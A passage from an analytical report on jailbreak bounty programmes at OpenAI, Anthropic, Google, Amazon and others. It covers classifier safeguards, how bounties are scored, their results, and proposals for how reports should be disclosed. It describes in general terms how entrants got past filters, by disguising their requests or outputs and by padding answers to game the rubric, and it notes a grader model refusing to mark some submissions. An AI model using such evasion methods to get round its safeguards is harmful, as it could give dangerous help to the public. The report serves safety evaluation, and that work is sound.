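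The safeguards may also change during the test. If OpenAI patches them after 25 people have failed, the next 25 attack a different system. If those 25 also fail, the bound for the patched version is 11%, because only they tested it. The patch probably makes the system stronger, so the earlier failures are still some evidence that the patched version is secure. But OpenAI also changes its models for other reasons, and a newer model can be worse at refusing dangerous requests, as the early version of GPT-6.2 Astra was.

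All of these calculations assume we know that no one succeeded, which we don't know for OpenAI's bounty. OpenAI might have paid a winner without announcing it, or a researcher might have found a jailbreak and not reported it. We also don't know how many people took part in the testing, so we can't justify putting a percentage on the bounty's results so far.

If one of the 50 testers had won, the upper bound on an average tester's chance of success would rise only from 5.8% to 9.1%, but we would know that a qualifying jailbreak existed. What OpenAI learned would then depend on the fix, and especially on whether the winner could get past the safeguards again.

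## How Anthropic has run its jailbreak bounties

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, began offering money for universal jailbreaks almost a year before OpenAI did, and it has published far more about what researchers found. It announced its first such bounty in August 2024, in *Expanding our model safety bug bounty program*. The top reward was $15,000, for a new universal jailbreak in a high-risk area such as hacking or chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons. Researchers needed an invitation, and Anthropic ran the programme with HackerOne, a company that manages bug bounties.

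Entrants would attack safeguards that Anthropic had not yet released, so Anthropic could change them before customers relied on them. A jailbreak would count as universal if it got the model to answer a set number of specific harmful questions.

Anthropic was already paying invited researchers to find safety problems in its released models when Axios' *Anthropic wants to pay hackers to find model flaws* (2024) reported that no tech company had a formal process for paying outsiders who found safety flaws in a chatbot's answers. The report slightly overstated the case, but it suggests that nobody had a public bounty scheme for universal jailbreaks before Anthropic's.

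### The prototype and its filters

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025), published the following January, seems to report the results, since the partner and the top prize are the same. The paper covers only CBRN questions, not hacking.

Constitutional Classifiers are filters that Anthropic trains from a written list of rules, the "constitution", for what content to allow and block. The rules allow explaining high-school chemistry, for example, but not helping someone buy restricted chemicals. A language model without safety training writes many example questions and answers for each rule. Anthropic then translates and rephrases the examples, rewrites some in the style of known jailbreaks, and trains the filters on the results. In the version that entrants attacked, one filter read the user's input, and a second read the answer as the model wrote it and could stop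 it partway through. When a new danger comes up, Anthropic can change the rules and generate new training data without collecting real examples.

Sharma and colleagues define a universal jailbreak as a prompting approach that reliably bypasses the safeguards on the vast majority of questions in a field and extracts highly detailed harmful information. They chose these conditions to reflect a novice attacker who can't check scientific claims and needs detailed help with most steps of a project. Because the definition includes approaches that reword each request, even automatically, it is closer to the "strategy" in OpenAI's system card than to the "prompt" on its bounty page.

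For the bounty, Anthropic wrote ten questions that revealed nothing dangerous in themselves. About 800 people applied, and Anthropic invited 405 based on their experience, available time and ethical judgment. Fewer than half of those invited, 183 people, were active, which meant sending at least 15 queries and being blocked at least three times.

Anthropic estimated participants' working time from usage logs and checked the estimate against a survey. The central estimate was 4,720 hours, or about 26 per active person, with a 90% confidence interval from 3,242 to 7,417. The better-known figure of "over 3,000 hours" is the low end of that range. The estimate depends on self-reported hours, and the paper warns that it may be too high.

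### How much detail counted as an answer

Unlike OpenAI, Anthropic has published how it decides whether an answer counts. Anthropic compares it with answers from a model that has no safeguards.

Anthropic first put each question to a version of its model trained to be helpful without refusing. A language model then used those answers to write a rubric listing the key information they usually contained. Another model scored each entrant's answer against the rubric. The answer passed if it scored at least half the average for the non-refusing model's answers to that question.

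This method lets a company mark thousands of answers cheaply and by the same standard. Like the rubrics in OpenAI's own red teaming, it also accounts for jailbreaks that get an answer but make it worse. But the rubric is based on what the unguarded model tends to write, so it measures how closely an answer resembles that model's answers and does not directly measure whether the information is correct. If the unguarded model usually made a particular mistake, an entrant could presumably score a point for repeating it.

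Entrants soon worked out how to exploit the marking. According to Sharma and colleagues, entrants with the best-scoring reports mostly reworded questions to look innocent or got very long answers, which earned points through their length. The researchers think many of these answers were much less useful than their scores suggested, and concluded that the marking, rather than the filters, was the weakest part of the system. That may be right, but it is also convenient for the people who built the filters. A rubric that gives too many points to harmless text could also give too few to a short, dangerous answer.

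For most of the programme, entrants could submit once, learn which of their answers had passed, and try again, but a real attacker with no scientific training would not get that feedback.

### What the prototype bounty found

None of the 113 reports contained answers to all ten questions, even when Anthropic required only half as much detail as the unguarded model gave. By that standard, nine contained answers to more than six. When Anthropic required as much detail as the unguarded model gave, no report contained answers to more than five, and the most successful entrant reached only six by combining several reports.

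These are good results for the filters, but the single-jailbreak rule doesn't show how much the entrants extracted between them. Four reports contained an answer to the hardest question that met the half-detail standard, and more than 30 did for the easiest, so a group that pooled its reports would have had passing answers to all ten. Some of those answers were probably padded or harmless.

Willison (2025), a software developer who writes about language models, was similarly disappointed that Anthropic had set a single universal jailbreak as the goal, because a jailbreak that worked on only some of the questions would still reveal a worrying gap. His criticism applies better to the headline result than to the bounty, because Anthropic scaled its payments to the number of questions answered and paid out $95,000 although nobody won the full prize. Just under $3,000 of that was for filling in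 the survey on hours. Using the central estimate of hours, entrants earned an average of about $20 an hour.

One report at first seemed to describe a jailbreak that worked on all ten questions. Anthropic found that a mistake in its setup of the system let up to 128 tokens (roughly a hundred words) through after the output filter had flagged a response. It didn't count this as a universal jailbreak, because the filter had worked. That is reasonable for a study of filters, but the difference wouldn't matter to an attacker, and a bounty on a finished product ought to pay for such a finding.

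The paper also estimates how much the filters would hinder a real project. It assumes that an attacker as good as the best entrant would have a 60% chance of getting a detailed answer at each step, and would otherwise get partial information. For a project with many steps, it finds that the safeguards could cut the help an attacker gets by several orders of magnitude. At 60% per step, an attacker would get detailed answers to all ten steps of a ten-step project only 0.6% of the time. But that calculation treats the steps as independent and allows only one try at each, and the paper describes its model as illustrative.

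The biggest caveat is that the prototype refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service. A company can make almost any filter harder to beat by letting it block more, so the bounty showed only that people struggled to find a universal jailbreak for a system that refused too many ordinary users' requests to be sold.

Anthropic then built a more practical version with smaller filters and a much longer list of permitted content. In a sample of 5,000 Claude.ai conversations, it raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points (about 19 conversations), which was not statistically significant. It also added 23.7% to the cost of running the model. It cut the success rate of 10,000 machine-written jailbreak prompts from 86% to 4.4%. No one had yet attacked this version in a bounty, and machine-written prompts don't adapt to a new defence.

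### The open challenge of February 2025

Anthropic opened a jailbreaking contest to the public on 3 February 2025. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), a post that Anthropic updated during the contest, describes a week-long web demonstration with eight levels, each a question about chemical weapons. Anyone could take part, and Willison copied the first question onto his blog. There was no prize until 5 February, when Anthropic offered $10,000 to the first person to pass all eight levels and $20,000 to the first to do so with a universal jailbreak.

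Anthropic offered a fixed prize for a universal jailbreak five months before OpenAI did, although some press reports have suggested that OpenAI was the first developer to do so. OpenAI's first bounty had the same two-prize structure as Anthropic's. It may well have been the first fixed prize to cover biology, since the questions in Anthropic's challenge were all about chemical weapons.

Anthropic counted 339 participants, who had more than 300,000 chats with the system and spent about 3,700 hours on it. A chart in the post also shows 339 people passing the first level, so the count may leave out people who tried but didn't pass it.

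Nobody passed all eight levels in the first five days, but four entrants did on the sixth and seventh. Anthropic decided that only one of them, the team of Altynbek Ismailov and Salia Asanova, had found a universal jailbreak. It considered Hunter Senft-Grupp's entry borderline because the method needed substantial changes for some questions and parts of the answer as input for the last one. Valen Tagliabue, the first to finish, and Andres Aldana got answers to every question but did not meet the contest's definition of universal.

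Ismailov and Asanova won the $20,000 and Tagliabue the $10,000. Anthropic also paid the other two, though it had promised them nothing, bringing the total to $55,000. It published the result three days after the contest ended and added the winners' names five days later. It also described the types of attack that had worked best, in more detail than would be wise for a biology jailbreak that still worked on a released product. Broadly, the successful entrants disguised their requests, or disguised the answers so that the output filter didn't detect them.

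Only one of the four entrants who cleared the whole set of questions had clearly found a single method that worked throughout, so a company needs a definition of "universal" as well as a list of questions. HackerOne's *How Anthropic's Jailbreak Challenge Put AI Safety Defenses to the Test* describes a universal jailbreak as one that works consistently "with a single input", which sounds like OpenAI's one-prompt rule. But Anthropic objected to the borderline case because the changes were "nontrivial", so it would presumably have accepted small ones.

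The results are too limited to show that the prototype was secure and the practical version was not. The challenge produced one clear universal jailbreak in about 3,700 hours. If the prototype had been exactly as easy to beat, there would still have been about a 28% chance of finding none in 4,720 hours. The contests also differed in subject, questions and entrants, and many more people took part in the second.

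The marking also had a small problem. Anthropic used Claude as the marker, and it refused to mark about 1% of submissions, rising to 10% for the fourth question. Claude was an awkward choice because it is trained to avoid dangerous chemistry. Most people ran the marker again. Anthropic calculated that 0.26% of all the marks would have changed, and re-marked the two entrants who had passed the seventh level but not the eighth.

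Anthropic argues that the demonstration was easier for attackers than real life would be. The grader told them immediately whether an answer was good enough, whereas a real attacker might have to test it in a laboratory. Anthropic also left the filters unchanged all week and did not investigate people who repeatedly triggered them. Both points are fair, but entrants had only seven days, and an attacker working on a weapon would have far longer to search.

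### Tying the bounty to a safety standard

The next bounty was more directly connected to a product launch. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the counterpart of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, requires stricter protections once a model reaches certain dangerous abilities, or once Anthropic can't show that the model is well short of them. The stricter level, AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), covers misuse of the model for CBRN weapons and theft of the model.

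In May 2025, Anthropic (2025) offered up to $25,000 for universal jailbreaks of an updated, unreleased set of classifiers, which it attached to Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Entry was again by invitation, with places for people from the 2024 programme and new applicants. Anthropic said it kept the group closed so that it could respond to reports quickly.

The bounty closed on 18 May. Four days later Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with the ASL-3 protections switched on and moved the entrants to a new bounty on that model. Like OpenAI with ChatGPT agent, Anthropic applied the protections as a precaution, before it had determined whether the model needed them. *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (Anthropic, 2025) explains that the company had prepared them in advance because it expected models close to the threshold soon.

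Outsiders tested the safeguards before release, unlike in OpenAI's first three rounds. Anthropic could have delayed the launch or changed the filters in response to a jailbreak reported in early May, but would have had very little time to act on anything found in the final days.

Anthropic lists the bounty among the measures it uses to meet the ASL-3 standard, alongside the classifiers and a slower, more powerful check for jailbreaks that runs after the conversation. Its reasoning is therefore circular in the same way as OpenAI's. On the day Opus 4 came out, Anthropic also began accepting reports of universal jailbreaks for biological threats that people had seen on social media or public forums.

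### The later rounds and Constitutional Classifiers++

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, January 2026) reports results for four successive versions of the filters. The first guarded Claude 3.7 Sonnet and the second guarded Claude Opus 4, with top rewards of $25,000 to $35,000 across the series. These details fit the two bounties that Anthropic announced in May 2025, so the first two sets of results probably come from those bounties, though the paper doesn't name them.

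Each round used eight CBRN questions and the half-detail standard. The paper calls a jailbreak "high-risk" if it gets the model to answer more than five of the questions and treats it as universal if it gets answers to all eight.

The first version had separate filters for questions and answers, like the prototype. Attackers had learned to get past them with answers that looked harmless without the question. The second version replaced the pair with one filter that checks the answer together with the question. In the third, a filter that needs little computation screens all traffic and passes about a tenth of it to a stronger one. The fourth, for Claude Sonnet 4.5, does the first screening with a probe, which reads the numbers inside the model much as OpenAI's activation classifiers do. The probe adds almost no computation because the model has already computed those numbers.

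| Version | Attempts | High-risk jailbreaks | Of those, universal | High-risk per 1,000 attempts | Ordinary traffic refused | Computing cost, first version = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate filters | 695,000 | 13 | 4 | 0.019 | 0.073% | 100 |
| One combined filter | 226,000 | 2 | 1 | 0.009 | 0.038% | 150 |
| Two stages | 569,000 | 5 | 0 | 0.009 | 0.036% | 27.8 |
| Two stages with probe | 198,000 | 1 | 0 | 0.005 | 0.050% | 3.5 |

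The system clearly refuses less and costs less to run than the prototype. It refuses one conversation in 2,000, down from nearly half.

The improvement in security is less certain because the counts are so small. At the first version's rate, 198,000 attempts would produce between three and four high-risk jailbreaks on average, but about 12% of the time they would produce one or none by chance. The questions and rewards also changed between rounds. The trend across all four versions is encouraging, but the change from any one version to the next is weak evidence on its own.

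Entrants reported spending an average of 27 hours on each of the four universal jailbreaks of the first version, and 100 hours on the only one against the second. If these were the filters Anthropic was preparing for ASL-3, the bounty worked as intended.

Anthropic reports 1,736 hours of testing on the final version, with no universal jailbreak found. By the same reasoning as for an OpenAI bounty without a winner, this result is consistent with one universal jailbreak per 580 hours or so of work. At 40 hours a week, 580 hours is less than four months of work for one person.

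Nobody in the bounty found a universal jailbreak for the two-stage version in 569,000 attempts. But according to a footnote in the paper, expert red teamers outside the bounty did, with a lot of effort and the help of automated tools. This is probably the best evidence anywhere of what a bounty without a winner can miss. Anthropic deserves credit for including it, since leaving it out would have made the main result look better.

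Anthropic's summary of the paper for general readers reports that a bug bounty found one universal jailbreak of the first-generation classifiers, while the paper itself reports four. The summary's figure may come from the open challenge of February 2025, and the paper's from the later testing on Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

Anthropic also changed the rules over time. Sharma and colleagues had noted that entrants were paid once they reached half the unguarded model's detail, so they had little reason to look for anything better. From the third version on, Cunningham and colleagues added 5% to the reward for each additional answer with at least 75% of the detail. They also raised the top reward to $35,000 and moved money away from jailbreaks that answered only a few questions.

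They had good reason to care about quality. They tested two known attacks on Claude Opus 4 using GPQA Diamond, a set of very hard science questions. The model normally got 74.2% right, but it got 49% under one attack and 32.3% under the other. Both attacks made the model considerably worse at science, but the difference between them suggests that an attacker who kept searching could find one that reduces accuracy less.

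Another company could easily copy two smaller changes. Anthropic replaced half of the eight questions and gave entrants the retired ones, with their rubrics, for practice. It says this improved the reports. It also stopped handing out general credits for its models, partly because people had misused them. To exclude users who joined for other purposes, it now counts attempts only from those whose queries its filters block more than 5% of the time.

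The paper does not report the number of participants in these rounds or the total Anthropic paid them, and it gives hours only for the last version. Anthropic has become less open about these figures since 2025.

### Fable 5 and grading by severity

Anthropic ran another outside bounty on Claude Fable 5 before its release in June 2026. Participants found no universal jailbreak in more than 1,000 hours, SecurityWeek reported. Expert Insights' *Anthropic Releases Frontier Mythos Model* adds that, according to Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute had made early progress towards one. Specialists again seem to have got further than bounty participants.

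Three days after the launch, the US government placed export controls on the model. Researchers at Amazon had bypassed some of its safeguards and got it to identify software vulnerabilities. Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality, so it suspended the model for everyone until 1 July. Anthropic argues in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that the jailbreak was minor because weaker, publicly available models found the same vulnerabilities. It still trained a new filter that blocks the technique over 99% of the time, and accepted that the filter would also interrupt harmless coding work more often.

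Anthropic now distinguishes minor jailbreaks, which unlock things it blocks only out of caution, from narrow harmful ones and universal ones. It said on 30 June that nobody had found a universal jailbreak of Fable 5. It had also rejected one public claim to have jailbroken the model. Kovacs reports that Anthropic said some of the outputs offered as evidence had not come from Fable 5 and the rest contained only general information already public.

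Anthropic is also working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others to draft a severity scale for jailbreaks that help with hacking. It runs from 0 to 4, and each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. In the July draft, Anthropic scores a jailbreak on how far it takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many different tasks it works on, how little effort it takes to use, and how easy it is to obtain. A jailbreak that adds nothing to what attackers already have gets a 0 overall, however widely it works. Staff can raise the calculated level but can't lower it.

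This scale treats universality as one of several factors in how dangerous a jailbreak is, whereas the bio bounties require it to win. A jailbreak that a trusted reporter keeps confidential scores 0 for how easy it is to obtain, so the same technique rates as less serious when a bounty hunter finds it than when someone posts it online. That makes sense for deciding how fast to react, but it would be a poor way to set a reward, because the company is paying for secrecy.

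The draft covers only hacking. Anthropic opened a HackerOne programme at the same time for hacking jailbreaks of Fable 5, but did not state the rewards in its announcements. The May 2026 rules of its general security bounty exclude jailbreaks and direct people to a separate address for model safety.

### OpenAI and Anthropic compared

| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Questions | Ten on biology and chemistry in 2025; five on biology for GPT-5.5; all unpublished | Ten on CBRN for the prototype; eight on chemical weapons in the open challenge; eight on CBRN in later rounds |
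| Winning condition | One prompt answers every question from a clean chat, without prompting moderation | One strategy answers every question in enough detail, compared with an unguarded model |
| Who could enter | People OpenAI accepted or invited | People Anthropic accepted or invited; anyone in February 2025 |
| What they attacked | Released products | Mostly test systems or unreleased safeguards |
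| Top prize | $25,000, then $50,000 | $15,000, $20,000 and $25,000, then $35,000 |
| Partial success | At OpenAI's discretion, plus $10,000 for using several prompts in 2025 | Usually scaled to the number of questions answered |
| Published outcome | No results found | Successes and failures for each main round to January 2026, with some gaps |
| Safety framework | Safeguards for High capability | Safeguards for ASL-3 |

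OpenAI's winning condition is closer to what an attacker would want, because it covers all the safeguards on a product that people use, while Anthropic's prototype bounty and open challenge used systems built for testing. Keeping its questions secret also lets OpenAI ask about the steps that matter most in a real project, as Sharma and colleagues themselves recommend. Anthropic had to choose questions that were safe to show to hundreds of people, or to everyone. OpenAI also now pays more, and its programme has no closing date.

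Anthropic does better than OpenAI at nearly everything that happens after an entrant submits a jailbreak. Its entrants know what standard an answer has to meet, and they can expect some money for a jailbreak that gets most of the questions answered. Outsiders can check the company's claims against published numbers, including some that reflect badly on it. Anthropic has done all this without having to publish a working biology jailbreak.

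Anthropic's written disclosure policy is also more generous than OpenAI's. Under its general security bounty, Anthropic supports researchers' right to publish once it has agreed to the timing, and promises never to stop them from reporting a similar flaw to another company. It also promises not to sue people who follow the rules in good faith. These terms cover ordinary security flaws, and the agreements that jailbreak testers sign may be stricter. But if OpenAI promised to let its testers report similar flaws to other companies, that would remove the strongest objection to its NDA.

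Anthropic has also tended to run its bounties at a more useful time, before the public depended on the safeguards. OpenAI could do the same by asking the researchers in its standing programme to test its next model before launch.

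## How Google, Amazon and others treat jailbreak reports, and OpenAI's other bounties

Most large AI developers apart from OpenAI and Anthropic don't advertise any payment for a jailbreak, however dangerous the answers it produces. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety, compared seven developers in its July 2025 table, *Bug Bounties for Model Vulnerabilities*. Only Anthropic was paying for universal jailbreaks. OpenAI's entry listed only unpaid early access for safety researchers, presumably because the ChatGPT agent bounty had not opened when the institute gathered its evidence.

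A year later, Barton-Cooper and Gleave wrote in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* (2026) that OpenAI and Anthropic were the only leading developers with any concrete way to report a jailbreak. Barton-Cooper has found universal jailbreaks in several companies' models, and Gleave runs FAR.AI, which tested ChatGPT agent and GPT-5 for OpenAI. They know the reporting channels first-hand, though they also have a stake in how companies treat outside testers.

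### Google's bounty and its feedback buttons

Google opened a separate bounty for its AI products in October 2025. According to SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program*, the largest reward is for attacks that change a victim's account or data in a flagship product, such as Search or the Gemini app. Infosecurity Magazine's *Google Launches AI Bug Bounty with $30,000 Top Reward* gives a higher maximum, which probably includes bonuses. The program doesn't pay for jailbreaks, and Barton-Cooper and Gleave found this was still true in August 2026.

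Google also excludes prompt injections, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that a model will read. But it will pay if such an attack causes a harm on its list, such as leaking another person's emails. So the programme mostly covers attacks on Google's users. A biology jailbreak doesn't fit any of the main reward categories, because the user is the attacker and the possible victims are members of the public.

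Google says a reward programme is the wrong format for problems with what a model writes, because it designed its programme for security flaws and abuse. It also says fixing such problems takes long-term work across several disciplines. An earlier version of Google's *Abuse Vulnerability Reward Program Rules* excluded harmful answers whose content was already available online. That rule is reasonable for most jailbreaks, but it doesn't cover a model that gives a novice help they could not easily find elsewhere.

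Google asks people to report bad answers through the product. When Barton-Cooper and Gleave tried this, they could give an answer a thumbs-down and label it unsafe, but they got no acknowledgement and couldn't track the report. Another form, for unlawful content, came with a warning that Google might take no action. Neither option had a place to explain the jailbreak. A thumbs-down may be enough for one bad answer, but someone with a universal jailbreak needs to report the method, since it will produce many more.

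### Amazon, Meta, SpaceXAI and Microsoft

Amazon is the main exception. In late 2025 it announced a private bounty for its Nova models that covers jailbreaks and possible misuse for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. *Amazon launches private AI bug bounty to strengthen Nova models*, a summary of the announcement, lists rewards of $200 to $25,000. It is unclear whether a universal biology jailbreak would earn the maximum.

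Amazon's Nova programme began with a live event in Austin, and Amazon planned to invite more researchers in early 2026. CyberScoop, a cybersecurity news site, reported that Amazon had already paid more than $55,000 for 30 AI flaws under its public bounty, an average of about $1,800 each. Barton-Cooper and Gleave don't count the Nova programme as a reporting route, perhaps because it is invitation-only.

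The evidence on Meta conflicts. In its bounty rules, Meta asks for reports that show privacy or security problems in its language models, such as a way to extract training data. Barton-Cooper and Gleave say Meta excludes jailbreaks, but the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) credits it with bug bounties that "cover catastrophic risk factors". Meta may have described a private programme when it answered the institute's survey. Its public rules are still the better guide to what a researcher without an invitation could be paid for.

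SpaceXAI, formerly xAI, excludes "model issues" from its bounty and asks people to email them to a given address. In October 2025, Barton-Cooper used that address to report a universal jailbreak, with redacted evidence that the model had given step-by-step guidance on building a chemical weapon. He received only an automated reply. This is one person's experience, but the report was serious.

Microsoft does not appear to advertise a prize for getting dangerous biological information out of its Copilot assistant. Someone who jailbreaks Copilot might be able to sell the finding to 0DIN, an outside bounty programme that has a category for jailbreaks and lists models from Microsoft, Google, Meta and others. The jailbreaks it will buy vary by model, and for one IBM model it won't pay for those about illegal drugs.

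### Paying a contest organiser instead

A developer that doesn't want to handle jailbreak reports can pay another company to organise the testing. Gray Swan, which ran the GPT-5 contest, relaunched its Arena platform in October 2026. Kahn (2026) reports in *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest* that Anthropic, Meta, Google DeepMind and Reflection AI sponsored $300,000 in prizes for the opening competition. That competition was about hijacking AI agents with hidden instructions, not biology.

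Gray Swan builds the test environments and sets the rules, so sponsors avoid much of the work of running a bounty. They also know the cost in advance. The same $300,000 would cover six of OpenAI's $50,000 prizes, but if OpenAI now rewards every winner, it can't predict how many prizes it will have to pay.

For biology, a company would probably want one of Gray Swan's private contests, in which vetted participants sign NDAs and sometimes attack models without guardrails. Such a contest would have most of the bio bounty's restrictions. Gray Swan also uses simulated environments, so a contest may not show whether a jailbreak would work despite the monitoring and account bans on a real product.

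The public contests are better at finding talented people without credentials. The most successful competitor on the original Arena was a lawyer from Melbourne, who might have struggled to show the experience OpenAI asks for. Gray Swan now offers beginners' challenges and training certificates, and it can invite top performers to work on paid tests. OpenAI could accept strong contest results in place of a professional record.

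Gray Swan may have more trouble finding such people in future. Its chief executive, Matt Fredrikson, told Kahn that fewer people are now both able and willing to do this work, because attacking agents takes more technical skill than fooling a chatbot. About 15,000 people belong to the Arena's online community, but Fredrikson said keeping them engaged had taken a lot of effort.

Contests also supply attacks that Gray Swan can reuse on other companies' models. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* reports how often jailbreaks succeed against each of 54 models. Attacks seeking help with biological weapons succeeded 6.2% of the time against Google's Gemini 4 Neon. On the equivalent chemical test, the rates were 5.7% for Gemini 4 Neon and 1.4% for GPT-6.2 Astra. If attempts were independent and equally likely to work, an attacker on the chemical test would need 12 attempts against the Google model,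 and 50 against OpenAI's, for at least an even chance of a success. One success is much less than a universal jailbreak, but outsiders can use these figures to compare companies, which they can't do with OpenAI's unpublished bounty results.

### OpenAI's security and safety bounties

OpenAI runs two other bounties, both public. The Security Bug Bounty pays for flaws in its software and has always been separate from work on jailbreaks. When it opened in 2023, OpenAI asked researchers to report model safety problems through a different form because such problems were "not individual, discrete bugs that can be directly fixed", as quoted in TechRadar's *OpenAI will give researchers up to 20k for finding security flaws*.

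OpenAI later raised its top security reward from $20,000 to $100,000 (SecurityWeek, *OpenAI Offering $100K Bounties for Critical Vulnerabilities*). Since November 2026, the maximum has been $172,000, including bonuses. A critical flaw in a core product such as ChatGPT normally earns up to $30,000, and only exceptional ones can earn the $100,000 base reward (Pogorelec, 2026, *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses*). OpenAI therefore pays more for a universal biology jailbreak than for most critical software flaws, at least before bonuses.

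The security programme also has clearer rules about rewards. When OpenAI raised its security bounties, it promised to apply the new rates to reports awaiting payment and to top up bounties awarded in the previous 30 days. It made no such public promise when it doubled the biology prize. OpenAI also pays security researchers more for high-quality reports. A similar bonus in the bio bounty could reward entrants for testing how far a jailbreak extends beyond the set questions.

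OpenAI launched the Safety Bug Bounty in March 2026 for AI risks that don't count as security flaws. It pays up to $7,500, according to Quinn, a reporter for the technology site DIGIT. OpenAI accepts reports of hijacked agents, leaked proprietary information, and ways to get around account restrictions and bans.

Ban evasion matters to biological safety because the safety case in OpenAI's system cards depends partly on bans. The Safety Bug Bounty can reward someone for finding a way back after a ban, which the bio bounty can't, so the two programmes together test more of OpenAI's defences. However, the $7,500 limit looks low for a flaw that could help an attacker keep using a jailbreak.

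The Safety Bug Bounty excludes ordinary jailbreaks, such as making a model use rude language or repeat information anyone can find with a search engine. OpenAI has not fully explained why it runs a separate, private programme for biology. The most likely reasons are that it wants to keep its questions secret and needs specialists to judge the answers.

The bio bounty appears to have dropped chemical questions in April 2026, so OpenAI now seems to offer no guaranteed prize for a universal jailbreak for chemical weapons. The company could still make an exception and reward one under the Safety Bug Bounty.

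| Programme | Payment for a jailbreak | What the programme mainly covers |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI bio bounty | $50,000 if universal; less for partial wins, at OpenAI's discretion | Biology |
| OpenAI Safety Bug Bounty | None, with possible exceptions | Hijacked agents, leaked proprietary information, ban evasion |
| OpenAI Security Bug Bounty | None | Software flaws |
| Anthropic's jailbreak bounty | Up to $35,000 | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons |
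| Google's AI bounty | None | Account tampering, data theft and similar attacks |
| Amazon's private Nova bounty | Yes; all rewards range from $200 to $25,000 | Jailbreaks, prompt injection, weapons misuse |
| Meta's public bounty | None | Privacy and security flaws |
| SpaceXAI's bounty | None | Conventional security flaws |

So far the Safety Bug Bounty seems to have paid out very little. *The potential value of AI safety bug bounty programs*, an Effective Altruism Forum post published while the GPT-5.5 bounty was open, reports that OpenAI had rewarded only six findings and that the average payment over the previous three months was $250, the minimum. Its most likely explanation is that OpenAI's systems are already fairly robust, but it also suggests that too few people know about the programme or that OpenAI judges reports strictly to save money. OpenAI publishes too little about rejected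 reports for outsiders to tell which explanation is right.

### Whether companies should pay for jailbreaks

Companies have some good reasons not to pay for jailbreaks. Reports can be hard to reproduce, and blocking one prompt may leave similar ones working. A public offer could attract far more reports than staff can check. *Google praised AI for finding bugs* (Keverenge, 2026) reports that Google temporarily stopped accepting some product reports through its open-source software bounty in October 2026 after a flood of automated submissions, many of them invalid. Jailbreak reports would probably be easier to mass-produce, since anyone can ask one model to write attacks on another and submit whatever looks alarming.

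A fixed question set deals with much of this. OpenAI can run a submitted prompt on the same questions several times and reject it if it fails, without arguing about whether a screenshot is dangerous. If 1,000 people each submitted one prompt and OpenAI ran each prompt ten times on five questions, software could mark the 50,000 answers before specialists looked at the few prompts that seemed to work. Requiring an answer to every question also excludes trivial results such as rude language. OpenAI further reduces the number of reports by vetting entrants.

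Marking would still be difficult. Entrants in Anthropic's first bounty exploited its automatic marking with long answers of doubtful value, so specialists would need to check any apparent winner. They should also check a sample of rejected prompts, in case the software missed short but dangerous answers.

The hardest objection to answer is that there is no single fix. Barton-Cooper and Gleave dispute Google's view that fixes take long-term effort, because some methods can block a whole class of jailbreaks using a few examples. Anthropic did something similar for Fable 5, though this interrupted more harmless work. But Barton-Cooper and Gleave also report that research by one of them found tens to hundreds of universal jailbreaks in two of the four leading models tested, by combining simple public techniques.

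If a model has a hundred universal jailbreaks, paying $50,000 for each would cost $5 million, and many might be variations on the same weakness. A company could limit the cost by paying the full prize only for a new type of jailbreak, but it would have to decide what counts as new and accept that researchers would find weaknesses faster than anyone could remove them. Google's argument shows that jailbreaks don't behave like ordinary bugs, but a company is still safer knowing about a serious one, even if it can't fix it straight away.

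The forum post argues that bounties should cover much more than universal jailbreaks. It objects to OpenAI's rule that a hijacked agent must misbehave at least half the time, and argues that a terrorist group might need only one successful jailbreak attempt. OpenAI believes a biological attacker would need repeated help. If so, saving the largest prize for universal jailbreaks makes sense, but it doesn't justify ignoring a narrow jailbreak that reliably gives detailed help with an especially dangerous step.

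Barton-Cooper and Gleave suggest that companies may also refuse reports to protect themselves from lawsuits. Legal scholars have warned that companies may avoid documenting their models' risks because the records could help people sue them for negligence. This is speculation about motives, and OpenAI and Anthropic accept reports despite facing the same legal risk. But that risk would give other companies a reason to prefer a feedback button to a formal reporting system.

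Companies could also pay according to severity, as many already do for software flaws. In November 2026 the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group whose members include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, proposed a common scale for jailbreaks. *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* (Ferreira, 2026) reports that the scale is based on how much capability a jailbreak gives an attacker, how widely it works and how easy it is to use. The draft that Anthropic published in July uses similar factors. With an agreed scale, a company could offer a moderate reward for a narrow but dangerous jailbreak and keep the top prize for a universal one.

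Barton-Cooper and Gleave go further and propose an independent organisation that would receive jailbreaks, grade them, alert every affected developer and pay the finder from a shared fund. Software security has had a body that coordinates reports between companies since 1988. Under the proposal, Google could contribute to rewards for jailbreaks without adding them to its own bounty, and companies would no longer be the only judges of how serious their failures were. For biology, though, the organisation would need to hold dangerous questions and working jailbreaks for several companies' models, so a leak from it could do more harm than a leak from any one developer.
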